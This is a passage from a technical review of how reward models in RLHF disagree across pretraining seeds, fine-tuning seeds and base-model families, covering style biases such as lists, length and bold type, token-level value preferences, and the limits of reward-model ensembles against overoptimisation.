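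As reinforcement learning takes the policy further from the answers that raters compared, the disagreement between reward models grows. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR against a single reward model and found that the rank correlation between different reward models' scores for the outputs fell as training went on. Rank correlation is 1 when two models put the outputs in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

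An earlier experiment at Anthropic found something similar by changing the comparisons instead of the seed. The researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, optimised a policy against one and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models were built on base models pretrained on the same data, so the experiment may have understated how far two reward models can diverge.

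Strong optimisation against a small reward model could make the policy much worse, as judged by a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. On Helpfulness, when the reward models had 220 million parameters, lowering the weight β of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the average judged score from 1.43 to −0.35. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised the score from 1.59 to 2.32, and it fell only slightly, to 2.25, at β = 0.01. By this measure, the larger reward models were much safer to optimise against. However, a judge trained on the same comparisons may share their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on the comparisons, to choose between outputs, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the policy worse.

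### Lists and length under five pretraining seeds

To identify which features the reward models disagreed about, Eisenstein and colleagues tracked several features of the outputs during reinforcement learning, using five reward models of 770 million parameters with different pretraining seeds. They chose these features by hand because the trained policies had changed dramatically on them, so we can't infer from the results how common such changes are among all measurable features of style.

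Lists are the most interesting of these features. In the Helpfulness data, roughly 8 per cent of replies contained a list, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning with β = 0.05, it rose to roughly 50 per cent under three of the five reward models. The preference for lists looks arbitrary, because raters showed no overall preference for them and reward models trained on the same comparisons apparently did not all raise the share equally.

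The matching 8 per cent figures don't prove that the comparisons left the value of lists undetermined, though. If lists occur mainly where a user asks for one, both replies to such a request would usually contain a list. Mixed pairs, in which only one reply has a list, would then be rare, and the data would provide very little evidence about the value of a list. If lists instead occur independently in the two replies, about 15 per cent of pairs would be mixed, or more than 3,000 of the roughly 22,000 used to train the reward models. In that case, equal shares would mean that raters split evenly on the mixed pairs, which is fairly good evidence that they have almost no average preference for or against lists.

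But with such a weak KL penalty, even a very slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose the policy starts with lists in 8 per cent of its replies and the reward model adds the same bonus to every list. By the formula for the ideal policy, a bonus of just 0.12 raises that share to 50 per cent at β = 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that bonus means 53 per cent of raters would choose a list over an equally good paragraph. If mixed pairs made up 15 per cent of the data, the reward model could learn a bonus of about 0.14 from a gap of one percentage point in list use between preferred and rejected replies. A gap that small could easily go unnoticed if both shares were reported as "roughly 8%".

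The rise in lists might come from a slight preference that raters really had, but the differences between the five reward models count against this. A preference that the data determined should appear in all five.

It is less clear how much they differed, because Eisenstein and colleagues give no figures in their text for the other two reward models. If the policies trained against those two stayed near 8 per cent, the seed determined whether a policy came to write lists half the time or hardly changed. If they reached 40 per cent, all five reward models rewarded lists, some slightly more strongly than others.

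They also trained a policy on the average of the five scores, which gives one indirect clue about the other two reward models. Its share of lists rose to roughly 50 per cent too. Under the same simple assumptions, three reward models with a bonus of 0.12 and two with no bonus would average about 0.07, which would raise the share only to 27 per cent. If the other two had penalties of 0.12, the share would reach only 12 per cent. To get to 50 per cent, the other two would have to favour lists about as much as the first three.

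The same result could also arise if the three bonuses were far above 0.12 and the share levelled off near one half because the remaining questions don't suit a list. Those three bonuses could then dominate the average even if the other two reward models gave lists no bonus. We can't tell from the published description which explanation is right. Eisenstein and colleagues present lists as an error that their reward models shared. The best-known example of a seed-dependent style preference may therefore be mostly a shared one, which all five reward models learned even though the comparisons did not clearly support it.

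On TL;DR, the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so every reward model could learn from the data to score longer summaries higher. During reinforcement learning, summaries grew substantially longer under each of the five models and doubled in length under the average of their scores. The resulting summaries were much longer than both the preferred and the rejected ones in the data. Raters also slightly favoured summaries that reused the post's wording, and under the average score, the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post doubled too.

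The comparisons contain evidence about the lengths that raters saw, but they hardly constrain the value of a summary twice as long, which might be better still, no better, or much too long. Strictly speaking, the reward at that length is undetermined, just as it is for a format that never appeared. All five reward models continued the upward trend, so comparing seeds would not have revealed that the data left the reward undetermined. The policy followed this trend toward longer summaries because these runs used β = 0.01, at which a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7.

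On XSum/NLI, all five reward models led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The reward is for not contradicting the article, and a short summary without numbers contains less that could be wrong, so this result probably has little to do with underspecification. The reward models may have been scoring factual consistency quite well, but the reward did not measure how informative a summary was.

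### Separating the reward model from the policy run

The list result may also partly reflect chance in policy training. A policy learns from answers it samples at random, and if it happens to sample several highly scored lists early on, it may start sampling more of them. Two policies trained against the same reward model could therefore end up with different shares of lists. Eisenstein and colleagues don't describe repeating the policy training with the same reward model, so their curves can't show how much of a difference comes from the reward model and how much from chance.

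Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, give some idea of how large that luck can be. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, eighty times with ordinary reinforcement learning against one fixed reward, then scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model that took no part in the training. The scores averaged 0.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. They estimated that 29 per cent of the runs ended up worse than the reference policy.

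Part of this spread must come from scoring a limited sample of answers from each policy. The spread is also in overall score, not in length or the use of lists, and GPT-2 is a weak model. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that one run per reward model is enough.

Newer work on language models supports the same conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measures how often models agree with the positions of an American political party after several sequences of training, each repeated with three seeds. It compares direct preference optimisation with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a prompt and learns from their relative rewards. Direct preference optimisation generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. GRPO may vary more because different seeds lead the model to write different answers to the same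 prompts, and those answers receive different rewards. These experiments concern political opinions, but the explanation would apply equally to a policy that happens to sample a few lists that score well.

Best-of-n avoids this problem because all the reward models choose from the same candidates. However, the seed experiments recorded style only in other tests, which didn't cleanly isolate the reward model's influence. Measuring the share of lists among the best-of-n winners would have isolated its influence on style with almost no extra work.

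### Ten reward heads on one frozen model

The fixed reward in the GPT-2 runs was the average of ten scores from a narrower seed experiment. Banerjee and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained a reward model on roughly 50,000 comparisons merged from several public datasets, stopping when the loss reached 0.3. The model's reward head is its final linear layer, which turns 2,048 internal features into a score. They then froze the rest of the network, added nine more reward heads, and trained all ten on the same comparisons. The ten reward models therefore use the same features and differ only in how they weight them.

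The paper calls them independently trained reward models and opens with an example in which they give widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. But scores for a single answer exaggerate the disagreement, because they include constant offsets that don't affect how a head ranks answers.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, provide the figures needed to correct for this. Using test pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, they calculated the variance across the ten heads for the preferred response's score and for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. A constant offset affects only the variance of the preferred response's score. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

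| RewardBench set | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears in the second column. The standard deviation falls from about 2 points to 1.2 for a typical chat pair, and from about 2.1 to 0.1 for a typical reasoning pair. The offsets can arise because each head may give a different weight to the internal features that all the responses share.

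The remaining gaps are real differences in preference. They are largest for ordinary chat, where style may matter most, but this is a guess because neither paper measures style. A small variance also doesn't necessarily mean that the heads agree about what is good. If the frozen network represents two responses almost identically, every head will give them nearly the same score.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the comparisons. The heads trained for 2,060 steps with a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵ and declined towards zero. An Adam-type optimiser typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each step, so a weight could move by about 0.01 over the whole run. A common default for a layer of this size draws the starting weights at random between −0.022 and 0.022. If the new heads began that way, much of their random start would have survived training.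 They could still have learned to rank responses well, since small movements in a consistent direction add up over 2,048 weights. But longer training on the same comparisons might have removed some of the disagreement, and that part would not be underspecification in the strict sense.

The study also doesn't report accuracy for the individual heads, so it doesn't show that they were equally accurate. It does show that reward models with identical features can learn different preferences, which usefully adds a newer model to the T5 results. The pretraining seed couldn't have contributed to these differences because there was only one base model.

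### Seeds in larger and newer models

Changing the fine-tuning seed is easy, and some recent papers do it as a routine check on their results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing which responses to compare, tests a reward model trained with five different seeds on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. Overall scores varied by only about 0.011, which would make the five models look nearly interchangeable, but scores varied by 0.072 on a part of the benchmark that the paper interprets as a test of subtle differences in preference.

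The same paper includes five training runs with the seed held fixed. Such runs can still differ, because large parallel computations don't always add numbers in the same order. A seed effect should get little weight unless it is larger than this variation.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies a similar test to language models, measuring their cognitive biases after fine-tuning on the same instructions with three seeds. The bias scores varied moderately from seed to seed, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, varied somewhat less. The pattern of bias scores averaged over the three seeds correlated strongly with that of the original fine-tuned model, so the seed changed the strength of individual biases more than the overall pattern. If reward models behave similarly, which has yet to be tested, a fine-tuning seed may change how much a reward model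 favors lists without often changing whether it favors them.

None of these experiments varies the pretraining seed. No later study appears to have repeated the T5 experiment's test of that seed on larger models, presumably because it requires pretraining the same base model several times. Eisenstein and colleagues released all fifteen of their base models, so anyone can rerun the fine-tuning, measure the style of the best-of-n winners and train several policies against each reward model. It is unknown whether the pretraining seed matters less and less as models grow beyond 3 billion parameters, as the Helpfulness figures faintly suggest.

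## Experiments that change only the base model

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained one language model five times, producing five similar models. Developers choosing a base for a reward model usually pick from models that differ more, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. These families differ in their training text, architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When two reward models start from different families but learn from the same human raters' comparisons, a lasting difference in their preferences must come from those family differences or from chance in training.

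### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short strings. A model's vocabulary contains a fixed number of them, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, so a reward model can score them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for doing this, called exhaustive token search. The method pairs a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in the vocabulary as the whole answer, and records the score. Different reward models score on different scales, but their rankings of the tokens can be compared.

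The method was applied to ten released reward models that did well on RewardBench, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The published scores for this pair also differ on style. In the Llama-based model, "LOVE" scored 3.25 and "love" 2.28, so capitals added almost a full point. Replacing "LOVE" with "freedom" added only 0.11. In the Gemma-based model, capitals added only about 0.2 to "love". The two models' scores have a similar spread, so scale doesn't explain the contrast. Capitals don't raise scores in general in the Llama-based model, since "freedom" scored slightly above "Freedom". Few raters, if any, can have compared "LOVE" with "love" as complete answers, so the comparisons provide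 little direct evidence about what either version should score.

One pair of models can't show how much the base model matters overall, so the team calculated Kendall's τ for all 45 pairs of the ten reward models. Kendall's τ is the share of token pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) attribute 27 per cent of the variance in ranking differences to the choice of base model (R² = 0.27).

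When Christian and colleagues put base model, developer, size and RewardBench position into one regression in 2025, RewardBench position accounted for most of the pattern, and the evidence for a separate base-model effect was weak (p < 0.10). These factors are hard to separate because they overlap in the ten models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and were in RewardBench's top five, while all six Llama-based models have 3 or 8 billion and ranked between tenth and twentieth. The 45 pairs also aren't independent, because each model appears in nine of them.

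Reward models from the same family can also differ. When the team used the ten models to rank thousands of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, "Unconditional love" came first for five of them. The top result was "Sports bra" for one Llama-based model and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

### Agency and communion

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models again, using word lists from psychology. Experts had sorted the words by whether they concern individual goals (agency, as in "success", "skills" and "capability") or relationships with other people (communion, as in "love", "friends" and "relationships"). The team used the models to score 263 entries from the lists as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, each in 27 wordings, so the experiment tests only two questions, but tests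 them thoroughly.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would rank it high for both prompts.

The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which the team describes as medium. If the ranks were normally distributed, a result picked at random from the Llama-based group would favour agency more than one from the Gemma-based group about 61 per cent of the time. The difference is relative, because both groups scored communion words highly. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion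 words and no agency words.

A second set of words, sorted by moral concern, gave less consistent results. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, only the difference in care reversed as expected. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a judgement about what is good.

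### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the probabilities each assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama again leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so at least part of it predates any training to be an assistant.

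They also compared the two language models by treating the difference between them as a reward, using the same reversed formula as direct preference optimisation. With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the result, the reward that would have produced the change is

r(x, y) = β · log(π_Llama(y | x) / π_Gemma(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Nobody made Llama by training Gemma on this reward. The formula just expresses what distinguishes the two models in the same terms as a reward model's preferences.

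In practice, the raw ratio gives extreme scores to junk. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the logarithm of the ratio is about 7, although neither model would ever write the token. The team therefore multiplies the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's, the score is

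½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they used the measure to compare the copy with the original, all ten words ranked at the top.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, positive scores mark tokens that Llama 3.2 3B favours and negative scores mark tokens that Gemma favours:

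| Gemma model compared with Llama 3.2 3B | "Freedom" | "Love" | Marker that opens bold type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

The last column is about format. A pair of asterisks starts bold type in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chatbots use for headings and lists. This marker had the most negative score against Gemma 2 2B of all the tokens in both vocabularies, further from zero than "Love". The score would be −0.5 if, for example, Gemma began its answer in bold 30 per cent of the time and Llama 1.2 per cent of the time.

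But the difference in bold almost disappears with the larger Gemma models, while the difference in "Love" grows. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, so that contrast is a difference between the families. The strong preference for bold may be specific to the smallest Gemma 2 model. The two columns also aren't independent, because when a model writes "Love" in bold, its first token is the bold marker, not the word. Some of the apparent growth in Gemma's preference for "Love" may therefore come from larger models using less bold.

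The habit of using bold may also have a different origin from the split over values. In the lists of likely first tokens that Christian and colleagues published in 2025, the bold marker ranks second for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B but isn't in the top twenty for the pretrained version. The pretrained model received a plainer prompt, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a model could plausibly learn formatting during instruction tuning, and a reward model built from the instruction-tuned version would inherit what that version had learned.

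All of these comparisons are between language models. A trained reward model may not keep its base model's tendencies, because it has a new output layer and has been trained further.

### Training on identical comparisons

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings to see which differences between the base models survive reward training. They trained one pair on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran exhaustive token search on the saved versions.

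The two models ranked agency and communion words most differently at the start of training. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Early on, each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages".

Training continued to change the two models during the plateau, but the changes no longer brought them closer on agency and communion. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model's token ranking had a Kendall's τ of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so about one in eight pairs of tokens were still in the opposite order from the final ranking.

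The team then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection called Unified Feedback. The gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and about 100,000 appeared necessary to mitigate it. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

It's not clear whether the number of comparisons or the number of training steps made the difference. Every run passed through its data twice in batches of 16, so the run with 13,000 comparisons took only about 1,600 steps and the one with 106,000 took about 13,000. The smallest runs ended before the Skywork gap levelled off, and longer training on the same 13,000 pairs might have narrowed their gap too, though the Skywork result suggests that extra steps alone eventually stop helping. Runs with the same number of steps but different amounts of data would separate the two explanations.

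Even where the gap closed, it may have closed for reasons other than evidence about agency and communion in the comparisons. Training on full-length answers can also change the scores of single words through shared features, which could push both models towards similar rankings whatever raters think of freedom and love. If the comparisons did carry weak evidence about these values, the early gap would reflect too little data rather than a strictly undetermined dimension.

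Convergence looks less general when a third base model is included. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others didn't narrow during training on Skywork and, if anything, seemed to widen. At 106,000 comparisons, it still differed from the Llama-based model. The figure of 100,000 comparisons comes from one pair of small base models on one contrast, so developers can't treat it as a general threshold.

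Much more data doesn't guarantee convergence. The developer of the "Love" and "Freedom" pair had trained Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and there was still a striking gap between them. But the developer used a different training method, which kept the part of the base model that predicts words and penalised changes that would damage its ability to write. This could easily have preserved the base model's preferences along with its fluency. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more targeted experiments. For now, the result is stronger evidence that the training method matters than that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to close the gap with ordinary training.

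The researchers' training method may also have preserved some of the base model's preferences. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a limited set of adjustments to them. Updating all the weights might let a reward model move further from its base. They also fixed the random seeds, so the study doesn't estimate how much the gap would vary between repeated runs. This matters most for the small differences between models trained on neighbouring amounts of data. The gap itself is unlikely to be an accident of one seed, because it recurs in ten released models, two families of language models and several new training runs.

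### From single words to full-length answers

One-word answers allow a complete search, but they are off-distribution for a reward model trained on paragraphs. We should expect reward models to depend most on their base models for such inputs, so the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" could exaggerate how much two reward models differ on ordinary chatbot answers.

Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers on the Gemma-based model from the "Love" and "Freedom" pair, starting with a filler string and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The best short answers the search found for the greatest thing ever were "LIFE." at 9.4 and "LOVE" at 9.0, both opening with the bold marker. "LOVE" on its own scored about 4.6. This fits with Gemma 2 2B's tendency to start in bold, but extra tokens or the full stop could also have raised the scores, and the study reports no matching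 search on the Llama-based model. Scoring the same answers with and without bold on both models would be a simple and much better test.

The best evidence on full-length responses comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who tested in *RewardBench 2* whether reward models favour text written by their own base models. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (the Allen Institute for AI's family of assistants developed from Llama) ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did.

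If Qwen's responses are simply better, every reward model should rank them higher, so comparing reward models with each other cancels out differences in quality. The lean also remained when the team separated reward models by training data. It can't come from pretraining alone, because Tulu and Llama's own instruction-tuned model were both trained from the same pretrained model, yet reward models built on them leaned in different directions. The study doesn't identify which feature causes the lean, which could be length, formatting, phrasing or something in the content.

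Malik and colleagues also tested how reward models treat equally good answers. A user who asks for a colour of the rainbow should be equally satisfied with "red" and "green", so a large difference between their scores is arbitrary. The "Ties" part of the benchmark rewards models for placing every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the spread among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong. The table gives scores for reward models trained on the same combined dataset:

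| Base model | Whole benchmark | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 64.9 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after instruction tuning | 68.2 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.3 | 87.6 |

The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models produced reward models with nearly the same overall score but an 11-point difference on Ties. Each row is the best of several runs with different settings, so the base model isn't strictly the only thing that varies. A low score on Ties can also come from ranking a wrong answer above a right one. Still, the table suggests that the choice of base model affects how strongly a reward model separates equally good answers, and that this effect may not be visible in overall benchmark scores.

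Christian and colleagues expect the highest-scoring words to influence a policy most, which follows from the mathematics if the policy would ever write them, but neither of their studies trained a policy to test this. Malik and colleagues did train policies, starting from Tulu 3 8B. Reward models built on Llama's instruction-tuned model had some of the best benchmark scores, but often failed to improve the policy on tests of skills such as mathematics and instruction following. The relationship between a reward model's base and the policy evidently matters for performance. The experiment didn't track style, so it doesn't show whether the policies picked up Llama's habits.

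Related work on language models examines something closer to tone. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models balance competing aims during training on feedback. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method. The pattern is the same, but the study tested language models, so it doesn't show what a reward model would do.

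### Arbitrary for raters, predictable for developers

A developer may choose Gemma over Llama for its licence, cost or benchmark scores. These reasons are unrelated to whether raters prefer freedom over love, or bold type over plain. A preference that a reward model inherits from its base model is therefore arbitrary from the raters' standpoint, even if many people share it.

Llama's lean towards agency recurs across versions and sizes, whereas a new seed shifts preferences unpredictably. Christian and colleagues also make this distinction. A developer could estimate the lean before collecting any comparisons by examining the base model's probabilities. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds would probably not remove it, and separate companies that build on the same base model may share the lean without knowing it.

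Where comparisons provide no evidence, a base model's preferences may be a better default than a random number, because the model learned them from an enormous amount of human writing. This is a reasonable argument for having some default, but it doesn't tell us which one to use when Llama, Gemma and Qwen disagree. The models' formatting habits may also owe more to each company's instruction tuning than to how people write.

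Comparing base models also can't reveal a preference that they all share. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to score more common English words higher. The effect was significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, and in seven when it asked for the worst. They suggest that reward models inherit this preference from their base models, which learn which words are common by predicting text. Positive words are also more common, and after the team controlled for that, the effect remained significant in only two models for the best thing but in eight for the worst. If they are right about the source, switching from Llama to Gemma would do little to expose the preference, because both learned to expect common words.

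## What reward ensembles detect and what they miss

Reward models with different seeds or base models score style differently, so developers can train several and combine their scores. This can help reduce the effect of a preference peculiar to one model, and differences between the scores can help show which ones to distrust. But reward ensembles can't show how raters would have judged a list.

### Ways to combine the scores

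Suppose five reward models for the short-prose assistant agree about every prose answer but have leftover list bonuses of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.2. The ensemble's score could be the mean, median or minimum of the five scores, or the mean minus their standard deviation, which penalises answers the models disagree about.

These rules need comparable scores, but each reward model adds its own arbitrary constant to its scores for a prompt. The table shows how large the effect is for a reference policy that writes lists 8 per cent of the time, with β = 0.2. In the last two columns, the model with the bonus of 0.8 scores every answer 3 points lower than before.

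| Rule | List bonus | Share of lists | List bonus after the shift | Share of lists after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 26% | 0.28 | 26% |
| Median | 0.30 | 28% | 0 | 8% |
| Minimum | −0.20 | 3% | 0.80 | 83% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.07 | 6% | 0.51 | 53% |

After the shift, the minimum always comes from the model that rewards lists most, so taking the minimum, the most cautious rule, produces the most lists. The shift leaves only the mean unaffected. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this problem with a small training penalty that centres every model's scores on the answers that raters compared.

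With the constants aligned, both cautious rules penalize lists because the five models score them differently. Prose avoids the penalty because all five models were trained on comparisons of prose and score it similarly. The rules therefore favour the styles that raters happened to see, whether or not raters would have preferred something else.

### Early results with synthetic and human labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging results from an early test of reward ensembles. The team replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled pairs of answers from a small language model, and the team trained five much smaller reward models on those labels with different fine-tuning seeds. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels to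 imitate disagreement among raters. They were looking for overoptimisation, in which the score that developers optimise keeps rising while the true score starts to fall.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models using best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. Ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model, and by up to about 75 per cent when the labels were noisy. Scoring each response by the ensemble's minimum, or by its mean minus a multiple of the variance, prevented overoptimisation. The mean alone did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-adjusted mean also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse.

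Two features of this experiment probably favoured the ensembles. The compared answers came from the kind of fine-tuned model that best-of-n later sampled from, so the comparisons would have covered most of the available styles. The labelling model also scores every style, and the experiment treats those scores as correct even when they reflect an arbitrary preference. Human raters, however, may have no preference between a list and a paragraph, or may never have seen the two side by side.

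Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and got more mixed results. They compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in their pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. On TL;DR with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a larger reward model judged how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the reference policy:

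| Reward used for best-of-n | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90% |

Varying the pretraining seed removed about a third of the losses, while varying only the fine-tuning seed removed about a seventh. In evaluations by PaLM 2, which was not trained on the comparisons, pretraining-seed ensembles also did better than fine-tuning-seed ensembles on TL;DR. On Helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single reward models.

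The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others, although cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on TL;DR. Coste and colleagues' preference for cautious rules therefore didn't carry over well to human labels.

Ensembles also failed to stop some of the most visible style changes during reinforcement learning, such as the growth of lists and the doubling of summary length. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user. They suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy far from that data, where all the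 reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these mixed results by separating the errors that ensemble members share from the errors that differ between them. For a given prompt, they write each reward model's score for an answer as

score = true quality + that model's constant for the prompt + that model's error on the answer.

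The constant can't change which answer wins under the mean, so only the errors matter. Suppose the ensemble has J members, each member's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error in the mean score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five members and independent errors, this is 0.2σ², so averaging removes four fifths of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.68σ², and averaging removes only about a third. We can express the same result as an effective ensemble size, the number of independent models that would do equally well:

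J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5.

Adding members to the ensemble hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.6 between members, even an unlimited number of reward models would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members measures the part of their error that averaging removes. If the constants are aligned, the expected variance of the members' scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which is 0.32σ² in the example. The mean can therefore be accurate even when the members disagree a great deal, because their errors cancel, and it can be badly wrong even when they agree almost perfectly.

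No rule for combining the scores can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose all five reward models score lists 0.5 higher than otherwise equally good prose. The lists may really be worth 0.5 more, or they may be worth nothing extra and every model has made the same mistake. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies from answer to answer. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about the errors.

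More optimisation can also undo the benefit of averaging. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much the ensemble is expected to overrate the answer it picks under best-of-n, leaving aside the prompt constant. If the errors don't have heavy tails, this limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of n, the number of candidates. When the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the limit for five models and 59 candidates equals the limit for one model and 16 candidates.

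The estimates from the T5 seed experiment fit this account. For the 3-billion-parameter reward models on TL;DR, 13 per cent of the variance in scores depended on the pretraining seed and 11 per cent on the fine-tuning seed, a total of 24 per cent for a single model. Averaging five fine-tuning seeds reduces this to about 15 per cent, and averaging five pretraining seeds reduces it to about 5 per cent. The win rates rise roughly in proportion to the variance removed, and at that rate removing the last 5 per cent would add only about one more point. However, three win rates are weak evidence. The 76 per cent common to all seeds includes both real quality and shared mistakes, and the scores don't show how much comes from each.

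Measuring shared errors in real reward models is hard because it requires knowing the true quality of each answer. Researchers often use another model's judgement instead. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in that judgement cannot be distinguished from an error that all the ensemble members share. In one audit, they estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, but that estimate may be too low because they measured quality with another learned model.

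A second independent measure of quality would solve the problem in principle, but one is hard to find for style. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders. An ensemble rated accurate using one judge could easily be rated biased using the other.

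Mathematics avoids this difficulty because a program can check the answer. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining or choosing among five reward models, using 32 candidate solutions for each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the models' scores picked out a correct solution on 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct candidate. None of the other rules was reliably better or worse than the mean. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The language model that wrote the solutions was very weak and got only 3 per cent of them right, so this result may not hold for stronger models.

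### When raters have expressed no preference

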